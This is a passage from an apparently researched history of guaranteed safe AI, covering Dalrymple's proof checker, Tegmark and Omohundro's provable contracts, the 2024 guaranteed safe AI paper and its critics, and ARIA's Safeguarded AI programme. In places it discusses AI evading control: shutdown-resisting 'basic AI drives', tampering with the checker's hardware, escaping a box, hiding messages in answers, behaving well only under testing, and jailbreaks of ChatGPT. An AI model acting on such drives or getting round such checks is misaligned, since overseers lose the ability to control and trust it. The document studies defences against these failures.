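### Why a separate checker avoids the Löbian obstacle

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that the obstacle, which lets a reasoner formally trust only weaker reasoners, looks like a major problem for people who want to build an AI. Dalrymple's checker avoids it by not trusting the AI's reasoning. The checker only has to verify that one finished file is a correct proof about one policy, whereas MIRI's agent A had to approve proofs that nobody had written yet.

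People still have to trust the checker's logic from outside the system. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent that trusts its own logic in this way can accept a finished proof from any source.

Dalrymple wanted to verify the checker too, and denied that this would lead to an endless series of checkers. Lean can prove that the checker's program applies its rules correctly and, if those rules belong to a weaker proof system than Lean's own, that they never lead to a false conclusion. People then have to trust Lean without a proof. This takes one step down the hierarchy of proof systems that MIRI studied. MIRI's hierarchy ran out of steps because each new agent needed a weaker system than the one before. Dalrymple's checker never changes, so one step is enough for any number of policies.

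A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* had suggested a similar arrangement for MIRI's agents. Each would refuse to act without a proof in the same system, or to build a successor that lacked this restriction. Such agents could never improve their basic logic, and the commenter asked whether this drawback was too severe. It probably isn't too severe for a stopgap with a fixed term.

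The obstacle could return when an AI designs other AIs. In Kolly and Segerie's account, the verified manager trains narrower policies while it runs. If the checker examines each policy first, the argument above still applies, but a long proof search is impractical for a policy that runs for only a minute. Alternatively, the manager's original certificate could cover every policy it might ever train. That certificate could assume the worst about all of them, but few useful managers would then pass. Or it could rely on the manager to train only policies that it can prove safe. The certificate's proof would then have to infer "the policy will be safe" from "the manager will have a proof", which is the step that stopped agent A. The same difficulty would arise if people let the AI replace the checker with one that uses an equally strong or stronger logic.

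The embedding problem could return because of the hardware. Every proof about the checker assumes that its computer works, and an AI that could tamper with the computer could make that assumption false. To prove that the AI can't do this, the modellers would have to include the machines that run and judge the AI in the world model. The AI would then be part of the world it reasons about, as in *Embedded Agency*. Dalrymple's guards and locked buildings reduce the risk, but somebody still has to assume that they work or model whether they do.

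### The list as a map of the field

Arb Research uses the 13 problems to classify research agendas in its annual review of technical AI safety, and readers of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) were already calling them the "orthodox" problems. Shallow Review's *Methodology* explains that, for the 2025 edition, the reviewers made their best guess about which problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded. They spent only about two hours on each entry.

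Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches 29 agendas to goals that fail in new situations, 26 to the deception of human supervisors and 24 to the difficulty of specifying values. It matches none to plans too complex to understand, which is odd because checking such plans is a central purpose of guaranteed safe AI. Arb instead matched that approach to five other problems: specifying values, goals that fail in new situations, deception, deals between superintelligences and escape from a box. It matched Kosoy's learning-theory research to specifying values, goals that fail in new situations and deals between superintelligences. Agent foundations and research on AIs that modify themselves have their own entries in the review, but the classification has no category for self-trust because Dalrymple's list had none.

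## 2023 and 2024: provably safe systems and guaranteed safe AI

Eleven days after Dalrymple posted his 13 problems, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) released *Provably safe systems*, which relied even more heavily on proof. They argue that people can keep control of AGI only by running it as programs that carry proofs of their own safety, on machines built to run nothing else. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Steve Omohundro had recommended mathematical proof for safe AI in 2013. In May 2024, both joined Dalrymple and 14 others in defining guaranteed safe AI.

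### From drives to proofs

Omohundro's 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" argued that an AI with almost any goal would try to protect itself, gather resources and keep its goals unchanged, because these would help it succeed. Even a chess-playing robot would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't win games while off. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about goals in 2006. The two men's circles overlapped, as Omohundro spoke at the Singularity Institute's summit in 2007 and has advised MIRI.

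In 2013 Omohundro's "Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good" combined the drives with formal methods. It proposed that developers first build limited but provably safe AI systems, then use them to help build more powerful ones. That year Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were asking how an agent could prove that its successor was safe, while Omohundro was more interested in proofs as a constraint that people impose from outside. He shared much of MIRI's reasoning about why advanced AI is dangerous, but not its mathematics of self-trust. Tegmark and Omohundro trace their approach to this paper, a 2018 talk by Tegmark and a 2023 talk by Omohundro, and they name no work by MIRI among its origins.

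### What no intelligence can do

Tegmark and Omohundro base their case on the fact that no AI, however clever, can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. A superintelligence might bribe a guard or talk its way out of a locked building, but it will never find two even numbers whose sum is odd. Because of this limit, people can use an AI's proofs without trusting the AI, as long as they check the proofs.

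Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may well find.

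This is correct for the lift with six states, where a full search settles the matter either way. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> possible states, and the shortest proof about it could be too long for anyone to write down. Such a computer might be safe even though nobody could prove it. The theorem also applies only to the computer as the axioms describe it. Like MIRI's 2013 slogan, the claim implies that every unproved system is broken. The argument supports only the weaker claim that people without a proof can't be sure they have found every hole before an adversary does, which is still a good reason to want proofs.

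### Programs and machines that check first

In 1998 George Necula's doctoral thesis introduced proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it will obey certain rules when run. The computer checks the proof before running the program. Early uses concerned simple rules, such as never treating one type of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to any requirement people can state formally, using AI to find proofs too complex for people to discover.

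They would also build the check into physical devices. A "provable contract" is a rule that secure hardware enforces before a device acts. For example, the hardware might block a chip from running code, or a drone from taking off, without a valid proof. A "meta-contract" would govern changes to other contracts, for example by requiring a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme would build safety checks into everything an AI might use, whereas Dalrymple's plan confines one powerful AI. Suppose terrorists want an AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory, release it from drones and spread propaganda afterwards. The program that designs molecules would reject any design without a proof of safety. If the terrorists used a different program, the chips in the data centre would not run it. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would have their own checks, and none of these defences would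 depend on the AI having good intentions.

The first locks would go on nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and the next on AI chips and the factories and supply chains that produce them. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with requirements that are easy to write down, such as requiring valid credentials to log in to a computer. They report that the code to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years, as evidence that people neglect even simple precautions.

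The scheme needs a worldwide standard for powerful hardware, because a single unrestricted data centre could run an unproved AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want regulation similar to drug approval, in which a company has to satisfy government experts before it can sell a product. Governments would have to agree on these rules and enforce them, as they would with Dalrymple's limits on computing power.

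Someone could also attack the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and circuits that then erase the device's secret keys. They list as an unsolved problem how to prove that a device detects every physically possible attack. They also concede that self-erasure makes a device easy for an attacker to disable.

### Replacing the neural network

Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that the programs carrying these proofs will be neural networks, because the insides of a language model look too messy to verify. They acknowledge that this is controversial, since nearly all the most capable AI systems are neural networks. They argue that networks are better than ordinary programs at learning, but not necessarily at running. Training can improve a network step by step because a small change to its numbers usually changes its errors only slightly, whereas a small change to a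 program often breaks it. But once training has found a good method, an ordinary program using it might run just as fast.

One way to get such a program is to ask the AI to write down what it knows, much as physicists turned their intuition about how objects fall into equations. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AGI might be able to do this well, by which point it could be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's network and work out its method, which would automate the research called mechanistic interpretability. As a test, they propose training a network to sort lists and then trying to recover a sorting program from it.

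Sorting is a fair place to start, but a short program for it is known to exist. Nobody knows whether a language model's skill at advising people can be written as a program that anyone could verify. Dalrymple and colleagues presented this route in 2024 as an alternative to their own. They thought it might be harder than building a world model, because a good strategy for a game can be far more complex than its rules.

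### Seventeen authors

At the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Tegmark, Dalrymple, Stuart Russell and the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio realised how similar their research plans were. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a "key causal factor" behind their paper on guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse of Oxford led the writing.

| Main background | Authors |
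|---|---|
| Formal verification and control | Abate, Barrett, Seshia, Wing |
| Machine learning, robotics and cognitive science | Bengio, Szegedy, Tenenbaum, Zhao, Zhi-Xuan |
| Logic, physics and AI in general | Halpern, Russell, Tegmark |
| AI safety | Ammann, Dalrymple, Goldhaber, Omohundro, Skalse |

The groups are approximate, and several people would fit in two of them. Nobody on the list gave MIRI as an employer, but Omohundro was not the only one with personal links to it. Dalrymple had often visited MIRI, and Skalse had written a well-known paper with Scott Garrabrant and others on how training can produce an AI with goals of its own.

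The paper names seven research agendas as central examples of the family. They are Christian Szegedy's work on translating mathematics into formal language, Jeannette Wing's "trustworthy AI", Sanjit Seshia's "verified AI", Russell's "provably beneficial AI", and the plans of Tegmark and Omohundro, Dalrymple, and Bengio. The paper describes a convergence between existing approaches and does not claim to have invented the three-part architecture. It suggests that the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961, may have been the first to have it.

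### The definition

Testing alone had a poor record, in the authors' view. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4%. (The bridges also support Daniel Dewey's view that early failures can show researchers which theory they need.)

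Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution. The specification should express the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model.

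In the formal version, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions, which may be a credal set, over what happens next. The specification gives each combination of policy and model a score between 0 and 1, such as the chance of an accident. The verifier calculates a range for the score. If the limit is 1% and the verifier can show that the chance of an accident is between 0 and 0.4%, the system passes. If it can only show a range of 0 to 3%, the system fails, even if the true chance is 0.2%.

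Dalrymple and colleagues place approaches to each part on a scale, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't read | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | Standard tests |
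| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automatic search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
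| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in any situation | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known rate of progress |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The proof about the lift uses a level 3 model, a level 3 specification and a level 10 verifier. The authors say that strong guarantees for an AI that nobody understands need a verifier at level 8 or above. Their definition of "guaranteed" is broader than most readers would expect, because it also includes weaker, "asymptotic" guarantees, in which an estimate would become correct if the computer ran for long enough. A computer that stops after a week may have missed the one input that causes a disaster.

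Bengio's plan illustrates level 2. A neural network learns to produce many theories of the world, each about as often as the evidence makes it probable. This guards against being confidently wrong in new situations, a common fault of learned models. Other parts of the same system can use stricter models. For example, an engineer might prove something about a sensor's circuits without any assumptions about the world, but have only a loose model of the people around the sensor.

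### A bound for a waterworks

A small calculation shows what such a guarantee depends on. Suppose an AI sets the chlorine level at a waterworks once a minute, and the specification forbids unsafe water. A verifier has proved that, in the world model, the chance of unsafe water on any one day is at most 0.05%. The engineers also believe that the chance that the world model is wrong in any given minute is at most one in a million.

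A day has 1,440 minutes, so by the formula Dalrymple and colleagues give for imperfect models, the chance that the model goes wrong at least once in a day is at most 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,440</sup>, or about 0.144%. If it never goes wrong, the real waterworks behaves as modelled, and the verifier's 0.05% limit applies. The daily chance of unsafe water is therefore at most the sum of the two, about 0.19%. If the same limit holds every day, whatever happened before, the guaranteed chance of getting through a year without unsafe water is about 49%.

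The result would be almost the same if the model's errors were not independent, because adding up 1,440 risks of one in a million also gives 0.144%, and that sum is a valid upper limit even if errors cluster. But the result depends heavily on the figure of one in a million, for which there is no proof. To be 95% confident of it from observation alone, the engineers would have to compare the model with the waterworks for about three million minutes, or almost six years, without finding an error. Even then, the AI might run the pumps in ways that nobody tried during those six years. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same weakness in the testing of self-driving cars, whose safety record may stop being a good guide if other drivers become more aggressive around them.

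The calculation also assumes that the specification names every harmful substance, and that the checker and its computer work. Dalrymple and colleagues would reduce the risk by monitoring the system as it runs. If the sensors disagree with the model, a simpler controller takes over. This controller must be able to bring the system to a safe state, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Shorter terms help for the same reason as in Dalrymple's original plan, but only if people use the breaks to correct the model, because dividing a year into days does not by itself reduce the year's risk.

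### From code to the climate

Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples of possible applications, which vary greatly in how close they are to something an engineer could build.

| Application | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program into another language | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security holes | What the program may receive and what an attacker can do |
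| Self-driving car | A ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller set for emergencies | The car, the road, the weather and other road users |
| Screening orders for DNA | Refuse sequences that could help make a pathogen or poison | How molecular structures cause disease |
| Stabilising the climate | Keep the climate stable and ecosystems healthy | How the climate responds to interventions |

Researchers had already solved simple cases of the first problem. The last is still only a goal, because nobody has defined a healthy ecosystem mathematically or built a climate model that could support such a proof. The other examples are household robots, medical diagnosis, managing data centres and replacing old software with verified versions.

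Several of these systems would need a definition of harm, and an appendix offers one based on Joseph Halpern's work on causation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a care robot gives a patient a drug, and the patient's health ends up at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot has done harm if the default is 0.7 and another drug would have produced 0.8, but not if no available drug would have produced more than 0.5.

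The definition can count doing nothing as an action, so it covers neglect, which Critch's boundaries did not. But someone has to choose the default, and the result can depend on that choice. With a default of 0.4, the robot would have done no harm, however well the other drug might have worked. The paper presents the definition as only a starting point.

### The other ancestors

Most of the paper's methods come from fields that predate MIRI or developed separately from it. Control engineers had long written safety specifications for machines, such as that a drone must stay within a certain region. Alessandro Abate's research includes neural-network certificates like those in Dalrymple's August 2023 post. Clark Barrett had helped develop some of the first tools for proving properties of neural networks.

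Seshia and two colleagues first set out their programme for verified AI in 2016. One of its ideas is to specify the whole system when nobody can specify a part. An engineer cannot fully specify a car's vision system, because there is no formula for which patterns of pixels are pedestrians. The engineer can still require that the car never hits anyone, and then work out how good its vision has to be. Seshia and his colleagues also proposed ways to split a proof about a large system into smaller proofs about its parts.

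Russell's contribution starts from uncertainty about what people want. In a game he and his colleagues devised, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. If the reward depends on bringing the right drink, the robot does better by watching the person, asking questions and accepting corrections. A verifier could check that a robot playing this game benefits the person, but the result would depend on assumptions about how people's behaviour reveals their wishes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many methods for learning what people want are sensitive to such assumptions.

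Among the paper's many references, five have clear ties to agent foundations or MIRI:

- Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* appears in a list of early warnings about advanced AI.
- The paper on corrigibility by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky is an example of work that could make an AI safer without ensuring that it is safe.
- David Manheim and Garrabrant's study of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once it becomes a target, supports the case for accurate specifications.
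- The paper that Skalse wrote with Garrabrant and others supports the claim that an AI might behave well only while people are testing it.
- Kosoy's post on infra-Bayesian physicalism is there too, although Dalrymple's 2022 plan left that theory out.

The paper does not cite tiling agents, logical induction, *Embedded Agency* or Critch's posts on boundaries. It draws on this tradition mostly for an account of how a capable AI could go wrong. The influence is clearest in a footnote on the specification, which says that the system must be able to satisfy it completely, "to relieve optimisation pressure". This is the reasoning behind the capped scores in Dalrymple's earlier plans, and an engineer specifying an ordinary controller would have little reason to think of it.

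### A proof about Mars

Critics objected that both papers promised far more than formal verification had ever delivered. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Dickson (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed safely on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to search for faults in the design of its landing computer, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all missions to Mars had failed, and by one analysis software accounted for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

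Dickson expects that proofs about AI will likewise cover rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. Dickson also accuses the proposals' supporters of believing in failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that this was unfair to the paper on guaranteed safe AI, whose specifications can allow a stated probability of harm. That is correct, but the criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro much better. They write that people who want to be sure their AGI never lies or escapes should run only versions that provably obey those requirements.

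Nora Ammann, who had helped coordinate the 2024 paper, answered Dickson and other critics at length with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann accepts that every model differs from the world but argues that a model can be inexact without being false. For example, a model might give only an upper bound of 50 degrees for a machine's temperature. If the real temperature is 31, the bound is correct, and it may be all that a safety proof needs. A model that is inexact only in this way is a "sound overapproximation".

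The difficulty is knowing that the temperature will stay below 50. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The engineers could not easily model the soft rubber of the bat, but adding three imaginary springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. A rough model can therefore be very useful, but a safety proof also requires a limit on how wrong the model can be, and Ammann acknowledges that nobody had proved one for this simulation.

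An older objection, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, was that a proof of safety might become irrelevant the next time physicists revised their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories appear to be completely accurate for the conditions AI systems work in, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. This is a reasonable answer about the basic laws, but it does not make it easier to calculate what trillions of cells will do.

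They also make a more general argument against doubts about world models, which is that in the scenarios that worry people most, an AI carries out complicated plans reliably, and it could not do this if the world were too complex to model. But an AI could have an accurate model that people cannot read. It also needs to predict only the results of its own plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

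### Viruses and missing data

Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless. Predicting its effects precisely would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need to start from data about a particular body. Scientists at Google had mapped one cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the complete brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

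Ammann replies that most of this detail is unnecessary. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check that no protein it makes could combine with a protein on the surface of human cells to let it in. This test would reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a whole body.

This example shows how a cautious model can make a problem smaller. The smaller problem is still very hard, because it requires reliable predictions of how each pair of proteins behaves. It also covers only one kind of danger, since a sequence could code for a poison or be inserted directly into human cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and was offered co-authorship, thought proposals of this type were hopelessly ambitious. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said they required something like a thousand years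 of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro defended a narrower goal in a comment on Ammann's post. A board of experts would list the safe sequences, and the machine would only have to refuse all others. An engineer could write that specification today. But in 2023 Omohundro and Tegmark had imagined AI systems that would not produce a design unless it was provably safe for humans. The list protects the machine from misuse but relies on the experts to judge which sequences are safe.

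### The cost of a proof

Proofs about software took an enormous amount of skilled work. Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort to verify seL4 "gargantuan", though they think human survival could justify spending trillions of dollars. They hope that AI will make proofs easier to produce. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but an AI that finds a good halfway point can shrink the search greatly. A search for a 40-step proof with two choices at each step covers about a trillion possibilities, but splitting it into two 20-step searches reduces that to about two million.

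Dickson agreed that AI would help to find proofs, but saw little evidence that it would soon help to write the models and specifications. Dickson argued that if writing them took a superintelligence, the help would come too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft models, suggest changes and search for surprising consequences, while people audited the results. Ammann also reported that AI provers' success rate on one benchmark had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

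Progress since then has supported the hopes for proofs. In 2026, AI agents wrote and verified a program called lean-zip, which is the kind of work that until recently had needed specialists. But lean-zip had an unusually simple specification, so it is weaker evidence about models of the physical world.

Faster proving would not solve every problem, even in a world made entirely of software. One of Dickson's readers pointed out that existing methods can be extended to prove that a program always does what its owner wants, but that it is much harder to prove that the program never harms anything else. For example, a series of harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a distant database. To rule that out, the proof would need a description of the database, including the bug.

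### Is this the machine in the proof?

Supporters hoped that rivals could cooperate without trusting each other, because anyone could check a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which work partly because each side can verify what the other is doing. Dickson answers that a buyer may be able to check a proof about a DNA synthesiser but can't check that the proof describes the machine on the bench, because the factory could have added a secret circuit or made a mistake. Checking is harder still for a chatbot, because the user can't see the machine.

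Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a certificate to a particular system. A chip could hold a secret key and sign a statement about the program it is running, which anyone could check remotely. The chatbot's user would no longer have to take the company's word for which program is answering, but everyone would have to trust the chip, as Ammann concedes. Dickson's inspectors would still have work to do, but they could concentrate on how a few types of chip are designed and made.

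### A narrower promise

In defending the programme, Ammann described more modest aims than many readers had supposed. Guaranteed safe AI suits scientifically well-understood fields, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for everything people might discuss. It also doesn't try to prove things about the internals of a large AI model, which Ammann agrees are too complex. Ammann describes it as safety engineering for AIs that are too dangerous to use directly but not yet able to discover new physics, and says that it is not an attempt to solve agent foundations.

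Control engineers already have a way to combine a clever controller with a safe one. The clever controller can act freely while a monitor checks a few steps ahead, switching to the safe controller before it would be unable to recover. The proof then has to cover only those few steps of the clever controller's behaviour, which partly answers Dickson's complaint about short periods.

Ammann also proposes a defence against an AI that hides messages or harmful side effects in its answers. If people ask for a solution and require a proof that it is the only one, the AI can only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 16 solutions are acceptable, its choice among them can convey up to four bits. But many useful questions, such as how to design a drug, have a vast number of good answers. One reader asked what share of economically valuable work would fit these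 limits.

Hatfield-Dodds thought supporters changed their examples to suit the argument, citing closed, well-understood fields to show that the method was feasible and the dangers of current and future AI to show that it was important. He also thought that nobody who had a guarantee would need to monitor the system. That goes too far, since a guarantee about a model gives people a good reason to check whether the model still fits. His main complaint was that nothing had been built, and he called the whole programme "vaporware". Another reader thought this was unfair, because less than a year had passed since the paper and ARIA and others were already funding projects to test the programme.

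## 2024 and 2025: ARIA's programme, its people and its money

Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million, was the first well-funded attempt to build guaranteed safe AI. ARIA, which funds research that it thinks would probably not happen otherwise, made Dalrymple one of its first programme directors in 2023. He held a first workshop that December, published the programme's thesis early in 2024 and invited applications in April. The programme's launch page compares the guarantees he wanted for AI to those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

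In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024), Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas. Each was a reply to a common objection.

| Technical area | Objection | What the teams had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and theory | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Experts who are not mathematicians can write models and specifications, and a program can check proofs about them |
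| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets a specification could not compete with one that doesn't | In a simulation, an AI with proven limits on its risk outperforms systems without them |
| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI | An organisation relies on one in its real operations |

### The gatekeeper

The thesis uses "gatekeeper" both for an AI that assesses other AIs and for the whole procedure an AI must pass before anyone uses it. Suppose an electricity grid operator wants an AI to decide when to charge and discharge its batteries.

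1. Engineers write a model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen to it. An AI assistant drafts parts of both, and people audit the result.
2. The developers take a copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models available, and train it to run the grid. They also simplify it to make proofs about it easier.
3. A second copy searches for a proof that this controller meets the specification.
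4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the program reports why, ideally with an example of the controller going wrong, and the training continues.
5. Representatives of the people affected decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Once the controller is running, a monitor and a simpler backup controller stand by in case the grid departs from the model.

In Dalrymple's example of a specification, the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000. Suppose the grid has a million equally likely futures, and people get hurt in 500 of them with the AI in charge. If everyone hurt in 450 of those futures would have been hurt even if the AI had done nothing, only the other 50 count towards the limit. That is half the permitted risk of 100 in a million.

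This definition has two odd consequences. An AI that does nothing always passes, however many people it could have saved, and a future with one victim counts the same as a future with a million. When Dalrymple revised the thesis later in 2024, he cited Joseph Halpern's work on measuring how much harm an action does, which could help with the second problem. He also wrote that, during the programme, specifications should focus on harm that the system itself might cause.

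### From one model of the world to many small ones

Much of this comes from the Open Agency Architecture, including untrusted search for proofs, version control for models and bargaining between groups of people. The main change was what Dalrymple proposed to build.

| | Open Agency Architecture (2022) | Safeguarded AI (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate goal | An AI that ends the acute risk period | A convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field |
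| World model | Everything that matters for preventing a catastrophe | Whatever matters for one task |
| Specification | No catastrophe | A limit on the harm that one system does |
| Scale | A model costing less than the Large Hadron Collider | £59 million for the whole programme |

Dalrymple wanted fields in which scientists already agree on how things work, can measure them well enough and can predict them without tiny errors growing out of control. The difficulty should come mostly from "just a lot of moving parts". Besides electricity grids, he suggested supply chains, mobile phone networks and clinical trials. A good field would also have problems of every size, from trivial ones to some that nobody could yet solve, so that the teams could see how hard a problem their methods could handle.

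This was a sensible way to choose a first test, but the test doesn't address the assumption the 2022 plan depended on most, that people can model everything relevant to ending the acute risk period. Success on a grid would show that AI can find proofs about large systems whose science is already known. It would be weak evidence that AI could do the same for human societies, for which nobody has a comparable theory.

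### Why rivals might agree

The larger ambition remained the reason for the demonstration. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* later said that the original programme was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would then agree to use superhuman AI only with such guarantees until it could defend humanity against rogue AIs.

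He illustrated this with a simple game in which two rivals each choose between ordinary AI and guaranteed AI. Guaranteed AI is less likely to cause a disaster, but it earns less for a number of years before the full profits become available. Each year of delay reduces the value of future profits by about 5%.

| | Years of restriction | Profit during those years, compared with ordinary AI | Total value kept |
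|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| What a successful programme might persuade them of | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| What Dalrymple thought the truth might be | 10 | 17% | 66% |

With the figures in the first row, the rivals prefer to race even if they could make a binding agreement not to. With the figures in the other two rows, each would rather use guaranteed AI as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. The Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each is tempted to break any agreement, lies between the two cases.

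The model also depends on how dangerous the rivals think ordinary AI is. If they think a disaster is unlikely, the stag hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma again, and a demonstration on a power grid would not convince them that a disaster is more likely.

Even in a stag hunt, each side wants to know what the other is doing. Dalrymple therefore wanted the tools and theory to be public, so that rivals could check certificates from each other's AIs. This arrangement loosely resembles FairBot, which cooperates once it has proved that its opponent will. But FairBot's proof concerns the other player's decision, whereas ARIA's certificates would show that a particular AI keeps to an agreed limit.

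### A certificate for a battery

A certificate for a very small system fits in a table. For example, a village might have a battery that holds ten units of energy. In a good hour, the controller adds one unit. In a bad hour, when there is too little wind, the village uses one. The engineers can't justify a single probability for a bad hour, but they are confident that it is always between 10% and 20%. The battery starts with seven units. To meet the specification, the chance that it runs out before it is full must be below one in 10,000.

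An AI offers this certificate, which gives a number to each level of charge:

| Units in the battery | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |

The checker has to confirm that, on average, the number never rises from one hour to the next. At seven units the number is 1. A bad hour would raise it to 4 and a good hour would lower it to 1/4, so the worst case is a 20% chance of a bad hour. The average is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1. If the chance of a bad hour is 10%, the average falls to 0.625. The checker completes the check by doing the same calculation for each level from one to nine.

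These sums limit the risk. The number starts at 1, so its average can never rise above 1. If the battery had a one in 10,000 chance of running out, those cases alone would add 16,384 ÷ 10,000, or about 1.6, to the average, and the other cases couldn't bring it back down to 1 because none of the numbers is negative. The chance is therefore at most one in 16,384, and the controller meets the specification.

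This is a supermartingale, the type of certificate that Dalrymple recommended in August 2023 as a counterpart to the Lyapunov function.

Finding the numbers is harder than checking them. Here they grow fourfold with every unit the battery loses. Threefold growth would pass the check but prove only that the risk is at most one in 2,187. Fivefold growth would fail because the average would rise. Only factors between about 3.73 and 4 prove what the specification requires. A countdown from 10 for an empty battery to 0 for a full one also passes, but it proves only that the risk is at most 30%. A bad guess fails the check or proves too little, but it never proves anything false about the model.

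With 20 villages, the batteries could be in about 670 billion billion combinations of states, so nobody could write out the table. The AI would have to find a formula or train a neural network that gives the numbers, and the checker would have to cover whole ranges of states at once. Mirco Giacobbe's ARIA-funded project at the University of Birmingham extends supermartingales to requirements about the order of events, such as the battery always recovering after running low.

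The certificate does not cover winds outside the model. If bad hours happened 25% of the time, the chance of running out would be about one in 2,300, more than four times the limit. The monitor might detect the change, but only after enough bad hours to distinguish it from bad luck.

Dalrymple was unsure whether AI could find strict proofs for systems that matter, so in the revised thesis he also accepted records of a randomised calculation that would approach the right answer if it ran for long enough. The random numbers would come from a public source, so that an AI could not repeat the calculation until it got a favourable result. Accepting these records brought the programme within reach of current machine learning but weakened its guarantee. The revised plan includes verifiers at levels 7 to 9 on the scale used by Dalrymple and colleagues. They had wanted at least level 8 for an AI that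 nobody understands.

### A language for every model

The first awards went to theorists. In its *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024), ARIA asked for mathematical languages for writing models, specifications and proofs that computers could handle in practice. According to ARIA's programme page, 22 projects are together meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of these languages. Dalrymple planned to judge the theorists largely by how much they built on each other's work.

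The languages have to connect models from different sciences. A lockdown, for instance, changes both an epidemic and the demand for electricity. Epidemiologists may describe the disease with differential equations, while engineers describe the grid as a network that jumps between states when a line fails. Dalrymple's list of existing modelling languages to unite also includes Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain facts depend on each other, and the programs behind large language models.

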